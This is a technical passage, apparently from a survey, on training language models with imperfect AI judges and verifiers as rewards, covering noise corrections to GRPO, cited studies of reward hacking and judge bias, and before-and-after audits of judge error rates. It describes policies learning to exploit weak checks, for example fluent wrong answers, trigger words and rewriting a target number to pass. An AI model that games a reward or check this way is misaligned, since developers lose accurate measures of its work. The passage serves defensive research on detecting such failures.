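Labels from the trained policy remove the bias from both methods, but they also remove most of the reason to use Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues compared Rogan–Gladen with ignoring the judge and averaging the same number of labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from a judge whose TPR and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen can be more precise only if both exceed about 0.85 and the accuracy being estimated is in a middle range. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. In the running example, 200 labels on base outputs give a standard error of 3.6 points with Rogan–Gladen and 3.5 points without a judge. Rogan–Gladen saves labels mainly when a developer reuses old ones, which is also when it depends most on the error rates staying constant.

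PPI++ makes better use of new labels, but its benefit also depends on the judge's quality. On base outputs, 200 labels combined with unlimited verdicts from the example judge are as informative as about 396 labels alone. On the trained outputs, where J has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35, they are equivalent to only about 243. The developer would get an unbiased estimate, but would need over 60% more labels than before training to reach the same precision.

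## Correcting the training reward with the same error rates

A developer who knows a judge's TPR and FPR can also use them during training to adjust each verdict before it becomes a reward. If the judge's errors are random flips at fixed rates, the adjustment makes the reward correct on average. It doesn't help when the judge rates some wrong answers above correct ones, because the adjusted reward keeps them in the same order.

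### Verdicts flipped at fixed rates

Suppose that the judge flips the true label at random, with a probability that depends only on the label. The expected reward for a response is then

FPR + J × (1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is wrong).

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant FPR drops out. What remains is the true reward multiplied by J.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad and colleagues show that the average standardized reward of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ² = acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate). In their simplest model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, accuracy p changes at the rate

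dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, which is why its sign decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. If J is zero, accuracy stays put. Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J, where noise only slows learning, as "rate, not fate".

The slowdown changes during training. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, J/σ is 1.41 when half the answers are correct, compared with 2 for a perfect judge, so learning runs at 70% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. At 95% accuracy, it runs at 45%. Late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the judge accepts every correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes rejects one. A policy trained with an imperfect judge may therefore be heading toward the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect judge, but still be well short of it when the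 training budget runs out.

### Tests of the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | FPR | Share of correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
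| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy policies would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more compute closes the accuracy gap in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on automatic checks). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with flipped verdicts and varied the number of answers sampled per question. The gap persisted as compute grew, with sharply diminishing returns. This counts against the advice that a developer can make up for a noisy judge by sampling more. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because in Rad and colleagues'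 equations sampling more answers per question only reduces the randomness of each update and does not restore the missing factor of J.

The two studies also differ on which error is worse. At equal J, false positives harmed Rad and colleagues' policy more, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives. The factor J/σ may explain part of this difference. When J is 0.3 and accuracy is 13%, the factor is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. Above 50% accuracy, it is larger with only false positives, and small Qwen models solve far more of GSM8K than of Rad and colleagues' coding problems.

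With a KL penalty, the prediction changes because the judge's errors lower the accuracy that training can reach. In the idealized case where training reaches the best policy for a given β and verdicts flip at fixed rates, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(βJ). Starting from 50% accuracy with β = 5, a perfect judge leads to 99.3%, a J of 0.7 to 97.1% and a J of 0.3 to 81.8%. Further training can't close these gaps, because the policy is already optimal for the noisy reward. Rad and colleagues find a similar equilibrium for GRPO, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that accuracy at equilibrium is strictly lower with noise than without.

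J doesn't predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate, either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

### The backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections from this noise model. The backward correction replaces the verdict, counted as 1 or 0, with

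corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single response. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a correct response and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one. The developer must know both error rates to make this correction. Dividing by J also magnifies noise here. The corrected reward of a correct response has a standard deviation of 0.43 with this judge, but 2.4 with a judge whose TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.4.

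The forward correction aims only to point the average update in the right direction, and it needs only the share of correct responses that the judge rejects, 1 − TPR. Weighting each response's contribution to the policy gradient as follows has this effect:

- 1 − TPR if the judge accepts it
- −TPR if the judge rejects it

For the example judge, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. A correct response gets an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. These averages differ by J, so the average update has the same direction as with true labels, but only J times the size. This version doesn't divide by J, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that it is more stable under heavy noise.

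The forward correction needs only one rate, which is useful when the checker is a set of rules that rejects correct answers in unusual formats. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

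### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another, and GRPO's standardization undoes both steps. In the first section's group of eight answers, the judge accepted five, so GRPO gives each accepted answer a standardized reward of 0.77 and each rejected one −1.29. If the developer changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.14 and −0.29 before standardization, the differences between rewards and the group's standard deviation grow by the same factor, so GRPO again gives 0.77 and −1.29.

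Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying their corrections after the standardization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead correct the rewards and change the divisor. They divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had, which is the square root of

variance of corrected rewards − [r̄ × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − r̄) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²,

where r̄ is the group's average corrected reward. The subtracted term is the extra variance that the flips add. For the example judge, this makes the update about 1.4 times as large on a question the policy gets right half the time, and 2.2 times as large on one it gets right 95% of the time. The correction works as a separate learning rate for each question.

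They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After that subtraction, the corrected reward is (verdict − average verdict) / J. The FPR cancels, so the correction only multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J. In the idealized case with a KL penalty, this restores the final accuracy the policy would reach with a perfect judge, but weakening the penalty by the same factor would do the same. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as "effectively a change in learning rate".

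### Gains from noise-corrected GRPO

When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped true labels at known rates, the correction raised accuracy by 0.5 to 15.5 points in all 16 combinations of model and noise level they tried with Dr. GRPO. It rarely recovered all the accuracy lost to the noise. When 40% of wrong answers were accepted and half the correct ones rejected, the correction raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.4% to 56.3%, well below the 74.3% the model reached without noise.

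They then used reward models, which are judges trained to give numerical scores, and turned the scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the questions and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. The table gives final accuracy with Dr. GRPO.

| Task | Policy | Judge | FPR | Correct answers rejected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
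|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code (APPS) | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code (APPS) | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

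All six results improved, but the fixed-flip model doesn't describe these judges well. AceMath has the higher J on GSM8K, 0.59 against 0.46, so policies should have learned faster from it, but both policies did worse with it. After correction, the two judges should have produced the same average update, yet the Llama policy's results with them ended nine points apart. One possible reason is that the FPR was measured on correct answers with altered numbers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot.

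Some of the differences may also be due to chance. With ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues tested a version that corrects the rewards but keeps the usual standardization. By their own argument, its updates are identical to those of uncorrected GRPO, but with the Llama judge it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. They read this as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm, but if the code matches the description, it shows that two equivalent runs can differ by almost four points. The full correction scored 79.1%, less than three points above the uncorrected run. Gupta and Joshi add that the runs left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected baseline by about six points.

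### A fluent wrong answer and a plain correct one

If J is positive, the backward correction is an increasing linear function of the verdict, so it can't reorder responses, just as correcting reported scores with shared error rates can't reorder policies. The forward weights are the verdict minus the TPR, so they also preserve the order.

The judge described earlier accepts fluent wrong answers more often than correct ones. One in ten of the base policy's wrong answers is fluent, so the judge's FPR on base outputs is 0.17 and its J is 0.53.

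| Answer | True reward | Average verdict | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fluent and wrong | 0 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 0.10 | −0.13 |

The correction works on average, since the base policy's wrong answers earn 0.9 × (−0.13) + 0.1 × 1.19 ≈ 0. But the fluent wrong answer still earns more than a correct one, and its lead has grown from 0.10 to 0.19, so the correction doesn't reduce the policy's incentive to write fluent errors.

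Measuring the rates again during training doesn't fix this, because the correction still uses one FPR for errors that the judge accepts at very different rates. If the FPR has risen to 0.65, J is 0.05, and the corrected reward of the fluent error is (0.80 − 0.65) / 0.05 = 3, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Once the FPR passes 0.7, J turns negative and the correction starts to penalize acceptance. At an FPR of 0.79, the fluent error gets a lower reward than the correct answer, but an obvious error gets (0.10 − 0.79) / (−0.09) = 7.7, so the policy would learn to write obvious errors.

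### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors with this kind of structure. They started from a maths dataset whose answer key consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were going to train. Earlier work had treated all of these answers as wrong, but 16.4% were correct. Removing those left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

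Training on these problems alone left the model 9 points less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark than training on a correct key. But its average reward was 149% higher, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong key.

In another experiment, where half the labels were wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, but it still did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. None of the five modified algorithms they tested gained more than two points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

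Accurate error rates didn't help because they are averages over the whole dataset. On a question with a wrong answer key, the checker always rejects the correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. J is therefore negative on that question, even if its average across the dataset is positive. A correction based on that average keeps rewarding the wrong answer, which the model was already inclined to give.

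The result also held for human mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed fixing. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the fixed ones. With the forward correction, it was 5.1 to 16.3 points lower. The errors in these experiments came from the answer key rather than an AI judge, but a judge that shares a policy's misconceptions would reward the same answers.

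### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

In their autumn 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi found that nobody had tested the method of Cai and colleagues or that of El Mansouri and colleagues against an exploitable false positive. Egashira and colleagues' faulty checkers, which produced plateaus and collapses, would provide such a test. A wrong answer containing the "python" trigger would likely still earn the same reward as a correct answer, because both get the same verdict and any correction based only on the verdict and fixed error rates gives the same reward whenever the verdict is the same.

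Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no correction based only on a training run's responses and verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one wrong. If the true labels were swapped, the training record would be the same, so an update that removes the errors in one case removes the correct answers in the other. Base error rates may not distinguish the two cases either, because swapping the labels leaves the TPR and FPR unchanged if the two kinds of answer were equally common before training.

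The closest later test replaced fixed error rates with true labels collected during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that already exploited a weak check in about a quarter of their answers. In one environment, the policy had to reach a target number using given numbers, but it could pass the weak check by rewriting the target. They audited a random 28% of the accepted answers with a stronger check. When the audit caught an exploit, the correction lowered the reward from 1.2 to −5.94 to make up for the exploits it missed.

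GRPO's standardization interfered with this correction too. One very low reward inflates the group's standard deviation, which limits the penalty on the caught answer. It also lowers the group's average, which raises every other answer relative to that average, including exploits that the audit missed. Li and colleagues calculated how strongly the expected update would favor the exploits in a group of four exploits and four honest failures. The result was +0.468 without audits, −0.468 with every accepted answer audited and +0.016 with the random audit. In training, the correction reduced exploitation, but the policies ended 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new problems than those trained with an audit that checked whole groups, starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers.

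## Checking a judge before training

A correction based on average error rates can't stop a policy from learning to write fluent errors, so a developer needs to know before training what the judge favors. The developer can find out using only the judge, the untrained policy and some true labels. The developer first lists features the judge might favor, then tests each one on labeled samples of the untrained policy's outputs and on edited copies of them. Next, the developer selects the outputs the judge rates highest from a large sample, which approximates training but takes less compute, and labels those too.

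### Listing features and labeling outputs

The features to check are those a policy can produce, such as length, confident wording, formatting, agreement with the user's stated opinion, and resemblance to the judge's own writing. Published benchmarks suggest others. JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers 12 types of bias, and even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of them. Judges also accept some responses that have no content, so the list should include empty and generic responses. The order in which a judge reads two responses can also bias its verdict, but a policy can't control the order, so training can't reinforce that bias directly.

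The responses to label should come from the policy that the developer is about to train, because a judge can look too good when it is tested on a weaker model's errors. In a side experiment, Zhang had two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs that had passed a weak set of tests and try to tell the wrong ones from the correct ones without running them. DeepSeek's AUC was 0.89 on programs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.62 on its own programs. MiMo did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the experiment found no clear sign that DeepSeek favored its own writing. The stronger model's errors may simply have been harder to see.

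### Separating correct responses from wrong ones

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 base outputs in the first section's table end with a confident sentence. The developer counts acceptances with and without the confident ending, separately for correct and wrong responses:

| | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | All, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ending | 270 of 300 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
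| No confident ending | 180 of 200 (90%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 230 of 600 (38%) |

Most of the 42-point difference in the last column comes from confident responses being correct more often in this example, not from bias. A judge that ignored the ending would still accept them 29 points more often. The bias appears in how the judge treats wrong responses, which it accepts four times as often when they end confidently, while the ending makes no difference to how often it accepts correct ones.

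The developer should also compare the 50% with the judge's TPR of 90%. These wrong responses still receive less reward on average than correct ones, unlike the fluent errors in the previous section.

Judges that choose between two responses need a similar split. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges that read both images and text, measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. It also shows how a biased judge can appear accurate. Its judges preferred informative answers, and they were right over 65% of the time on data where this preference favored the wrong answer in 32% of pairs. When the researchers rebalanced the data to raise that share to half, accuracy fell almost to chance. A policy that learns to write informative wrong answers would also increase the share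 of such pairs.

A single correlation can miss such a bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated the verdicts of 21 judges with the difference in length between the two responses, and every correlation was below 0.011. But they didn't split the pairs by which response was better. A judge that rewards extra length in wrong responses and penalizes it in correct ones could also have a correlation near zero.

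### Editing a response without changing its correctness

Even after the split, confident wrong responses may differ from other wrong responses in ways unrelated to confidence, such as containing subtler mistakes. To isolate the effect of confidence, the developer edits a response to add or remove it, keeps the answer the same, and runs the judge again.

The simplest edits add a fixed piece of text, such as the harmless padding that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added to responses in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs that should tie, such as the same response in plain prose and with formatting, so any consistent preference shows bias. To test whether a judge favors agreement with the user, a developer could keep the response fixed and change the opinion stated in the prompt, since a correct factual answer stays correct whether or not the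 user agrees with it.

A test of how an edit affects a judge has to apply the edit to both correct and wrong responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added invented citations to one response in each pair. Their judges included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse response, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models favored responses without the added citations, so a test that put citations only on worse responses would have made the models seem better at judging than they were.

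Some verdicts change even without an edit. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt again, so they subtracted such changes before attributing the rest to an edit. They also tested an edit that shouldn't matter, a note calling the assistant a software engineer. For the median decision model, this note changed about 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while notes saying that the assistant belonged to a particular social group changed about 3, so the models were reacting to the presence of a note, whatever it said about identity.

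Rewriting a whole response is riskier than adding a sentence, because the rewrite may change more than intended. Lukassen and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct maths solutions in an angry or cheerful tone. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, and the researchers note that an emotional tone can also make a solution less clear. Someone should therefore check a sample of the edited responses for correctness and clarity.

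If the reward is a score, the developer should compare scores as well as verdicts. For several of the edits, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A policy could learn from that difference in reward even though the verdict doesn't change.

### What recent judges favor

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one with a persuasive feature. The table gives the share of pairs each judge got right.

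| Feature of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unedited answers, so we can't attribute all the errors to bias. But the citation and confidence tests both used questions from TruthfulQA, so harder questions probably don't explain Gemma's 42-point drop between the two tests.

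Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite effect of citations. In their tests, both the 2026 language-model judges and the decision models became less likely to prefer the better response when it carried an invented citation. Differences in the edits may explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues worked references to studies and institutions into the answer, while Lukassen and colleagues appended a source in parentheses, and some of their sources were implausible. A developer therefore can't assume that a published result for "authority bias" applies to the citations a policy will write.

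Results on length also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues' measure of bias from padding was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. All five 2026 language-model judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Padding and emotional rewrites together lowered those five judges' accuracy on factual questions from 94–98% to 77–84%.

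Position bias has fallen the most. Swapping the two responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024. However, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points. It gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased.

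Almost all of these figures come from judges choosing between two responses. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test judges that score one response at a time, though many developers use such judges to produce a training reward. Developers can use the published figures to choose which features to test, but they still have to measure their effects with the judge, prompt and policy they will use in training.

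### Why a clean audit proves little

Suppose the judge always accepts responses with a certain feature, which appears in 0.5% of the policy's outputs. A random sample of 500 outputs will contain an average of 2.5 with the feature, and there is about an 8% chance (0.995⁵⁰⁰) that it will contain none.

That's too few to learn much from. If half the outputs are wrong, the sample contains on average 1.25 wrong outputs with the feature, and has a 29% chance of containing none. Suppose it contains two and the judge accepts both. The exact 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 16% to 100%, which includes an ordinary false positive rate of 20%. If the developer checks 20 features with two wrong outputs each, a judge with that false positive rate and no bias toward any feature would still accept both outputs for about one of the features.

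The feature barely affects the overall FPR either. If the judge accepts other wrong responses with probability 0.2, the feature raises the FPR by 0.4 percentage points, well below the 2.5-point standard error of an estimate from 250 wrong responses. Training could still make the feature appear in most wrong responses, as in the earlier example of a feature found in one wrong answer in 1,000.

The developer can find examples of a rare feature by searching the outputs before labeling them, but only if someone thought to list that feature. A program can count long responses, headings or particular phrases, and another language model can flag confident wording. A search of 10,000 outputs would find about 50 with the feature, roughly 25 of them wrong. The developer then labels only those 50, whereas random sampling would require labeling about 10,000 to find as many. The search also shows how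 often the policy already produces the feature, which helped determine how much harm the feature did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang's audit of unit tests shows that a small sample can easily miss faults in the tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs passing the original tests failed a larger set. For three tasks, one from each model family, the share was zero, yet more than half of the programs rewarded on them during training failed the larger set. The audit samples for these tasks contained only 4, 1 and 1 passing programs. With four passing programs and no failures on the larger set, the true share could be as high as 60%. Programs sampled during training exposed faults in 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

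### Letting the judge pick its favorites

A developer can find some unlisted features by sampling many responses to each prompt and labeling the one the judge scores highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, needs no training. With 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, a feature that appears in 0.5% of responses will appear at least once for about 39 prompts. If the judge scores responses with that feature above all others, about 39 of the 500 selected responses will have it, compared with two or three in a random sample of the same size. The developer can then read the selected responses that were labeled wrong and look for what they share.

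Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem and then judged them, and unit tests determined which programs were correct. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points. The share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

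As in the earlier example of picking from eight answers, some of the wider gap is due to chance, so the accuracy of the selected responses is easier to interpret. If the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 made random errors, and the policy were right half the time on every prompt, an accepted response would be correct about 82% of the time. If the selected responses are much less accurate than that, either the judge accepts certain errors more often than others or many prompts had no correct response to select. Labeling all the samples on a few prompts would show which explanation is right.

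The judge's instructions can reverse the result. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. For the programs it rated highest, Llama's acceptance rate was 11 points below their true pass rate under the strict instruction and 72 points above it under the lenient one. Under the lenient instruction, Llama accepted 92% of wrong programs even without selection, so the 72-point gap came mostly from accepting nearly everything. A developer should run the screen with the exact prompt that the judge will use to assign rewards in training.

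A clean result is also limited evidence because selection applies much less pressure than training. Choosing the best of N responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16. The policies in Wang's closest comparison had moved 5 to 16 nats when the FPR had risen 30% of the way to 1. Reaching 5 nats by selection would take about 400 responses per prompt. KL divergence is only a rough measure of pressure, but a judge that passes at N = 16 could still fail early in training. Zhou didn't train a policy on these programming problems, so the experiment doesn't test how well the screen predicts the outcome of training.

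### Predicting how badly a judge will fail

Zhou also proposes a risk score that needs no selection:

risk score = base FPR × (1 − base accuracy).

This is the share of all base outputs that are both wrong and accepted. In the original table it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Zhou reports that the score ranks settings by how far the judge will overstate accuracy after training. It does separate settings where the policy is usually right from those where it is usually wrong. It does less well on Zhou's four sizes of Qwen3, each of which acted as both policy and judge:

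| Model | Base accuracy | Base FPR | Risk score | Final acceptance rate minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The 8B model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest final gap. Base accuracy alone would have ordered five of the six pairs of models correctly, while the risk score ordered four. The score counts errors that the judge already accepts, but the damage also depends on how many rejected errors the policy can learn to replace with errors the judge accepts.

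Wang compared how well 11 measures taken before training predicted the rise in FPR across eight policy-judge pairs. The rise is again expressed as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Six of the measures are listed below, with signs set so that a positive correlation means the measure predicted in the expected direction.

| Measure before training | Rank correlation with the rise |
|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.95 |
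| Zhou's risk score | 0.88 |
| Judge's AUC | 0.76 |
| Base FPR | 0.71 |
| False positives after rewriting | 0.60 |
| Gain from surface edits | 0.43 |

The two tests based on changing the text did worst. This isn't surprising, because Wang's policies mostly ended up writing ordinary wrong solutions. Edits can show that a judge favors a feature, but the policy may not learn to exploit that feature.

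The calibration slope measures how steeply the odds that an answer is correct rise with the judge's raw score. With 11 measures and eight pairs, one measure could easily rank first by chance. Wang therefore fixed the slope's predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while AUC got all three right. The slope's predictions missed by 0.19 on average and AUC's by 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise.

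Wang calls the test inconclusive, because a random ordering of three judges is right one time in six. But the slope's near-perfect correlation did not hold in this test. Wang thinks the slope mostly reflects the numerical range of a judge's scores, which differs between model families. The risk score would also have ordered only two of the three pairs correctly. Because the policy was the same each time, the score depends only on the base FPR. The 7B OLMo judge had the lowest base FPR of the three but a larger rise than the 8B Llama judge.

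Zhang's audit of 16 programs per task predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training. The rank correlation between a task's audit result and its share of falsely rewarded programs during training was 0.80 in the first model family. Zhang then set the criteria for a replication before collecting its data, and found correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 in two more families. A developer could use such an audit to decide which tests to repair first. The audit doesn't predict how much harm the errors will do, and Zhang describes the result as "exposure, not final damage". The policies also didn't learn to exploit the errors in these unit tests, so the base model's programs remained a good guide to later ones. An audit might predict less well for an AI judge whose errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

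Of these measures, AUC is the best-supported predictor of severity, but the evidence comes from small policies solving one kind of maths problem. The risk score can flag settings with many accepted errors, but it shouldn't be used to choose between judges with similar scores. Even a perfect measure could only give the probability that a run will go wrong, because Zhou's five Gemma runs shared a starting point and only some of them went wrong.

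## Testing for a change in error rates after training

After training, a developer can label some of the trained policy's outputs and compare the judge's error rates on them with its rates on base outputs, instead of having to predict whether the judge will fail.

The labels have to come from outside the training run. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete log of prompts, responses and verdicts gives a monitor no advantage even in detecting that a policy is earning rewards for wrong answers, which is easier than identifying which answers are wrong.

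### The before-and-after test

The basic test has six steps:

1. Fix the judge's model version, instructions and score threshold.
2. Set aside prompts that the policy won't train on, and keep their answers away from the judge.
3. Sample a response to each prompt from the base policy and another from the trained policy, with the same sampling settings.
4. Run the judge on both sets of responses in the same session.
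5. Label a random sample of each set, whatever the judge decided. Reviewers shouldn't know the verdict or which policy wrote the response.
6. Compare the two FPRs among wrong responses, and the two TPRs among correct ones.

Zhou calls the true labels in such an audit a hidden anchor, because they never appear in the judge's prompt or affect the reward.

Suppose the audit finds 100 wrong responses in each set, and the judge accepted 20 of the base policy's and 35 of the trained policy's. The FPR rose by 0.15. The standard error of that difference is

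√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.062,

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27. The judge has almost certainly become worse at catching this policy's errors, but the rise could be small or very large.

The developer can also run the same comparison as a regression. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, describe a version for checking whether diagnostic codes are equally accurate in treated and untreated patients. For a judge it becomes

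log-odds of acceptance = α₀ + α₁ × correct + α₂ × trained + α₃ × correct × trained,

where "correct" and "trained" are each 1 or 0. The judge's errors are nondifferential between the two policies only if α₂ and α₃ are both zero. In the example α₂ is 0.77, the rise in the log-odds of accepting a wrong response. Testing α₃ alone would be a mistake, because it is also zero when the judge has become more lenient towards correct and wrong responses by the same amount. The advantage over comparing two percentages is that the developer can add other terms, such as response length, to see whether they account for the change.

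A developer who has an answer key for every prompt can run the comparison at every training step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter policy. An exact checker scored every response, while a deliberately degraded checker supplied the reward. Degraded checkers that still ranked responses correctly, including an AI judge, did no harm. A gap between verdicts and true labels is therefore a reason to look at what the policy has learned, but it doesn't by itself prove that training went wrong.

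### How many labels the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in FPR from f₁ to f₂ at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about

7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

wrong responses from each policy. Nobody knows which responses are wrong before labeling them, so an accurate policy makes the test expensive. The table assumes a base FPR of 0.20 and the same accuracy for both policies.

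| New FPR | Wrong responses per set | Labels per set, 50% accuracy | Labels per set, 80% accuracy | Labels per set, 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,090 | 2,180 | 5,450 | 21,800 |
| 0.30 | 290 | 580 | 1,450 | 5,800 |
| 0.40 | 80 | 160 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 72 | 180 | 720 |

Rises as large as those in Wang's experiments can be detected with few labeled responses. The smallest, from 0.16 to 0.47, would take a little over 30 wrong responses from each policy. If experts have to write the labels, most developers could not collect enough to detect a rise of five percentage points.

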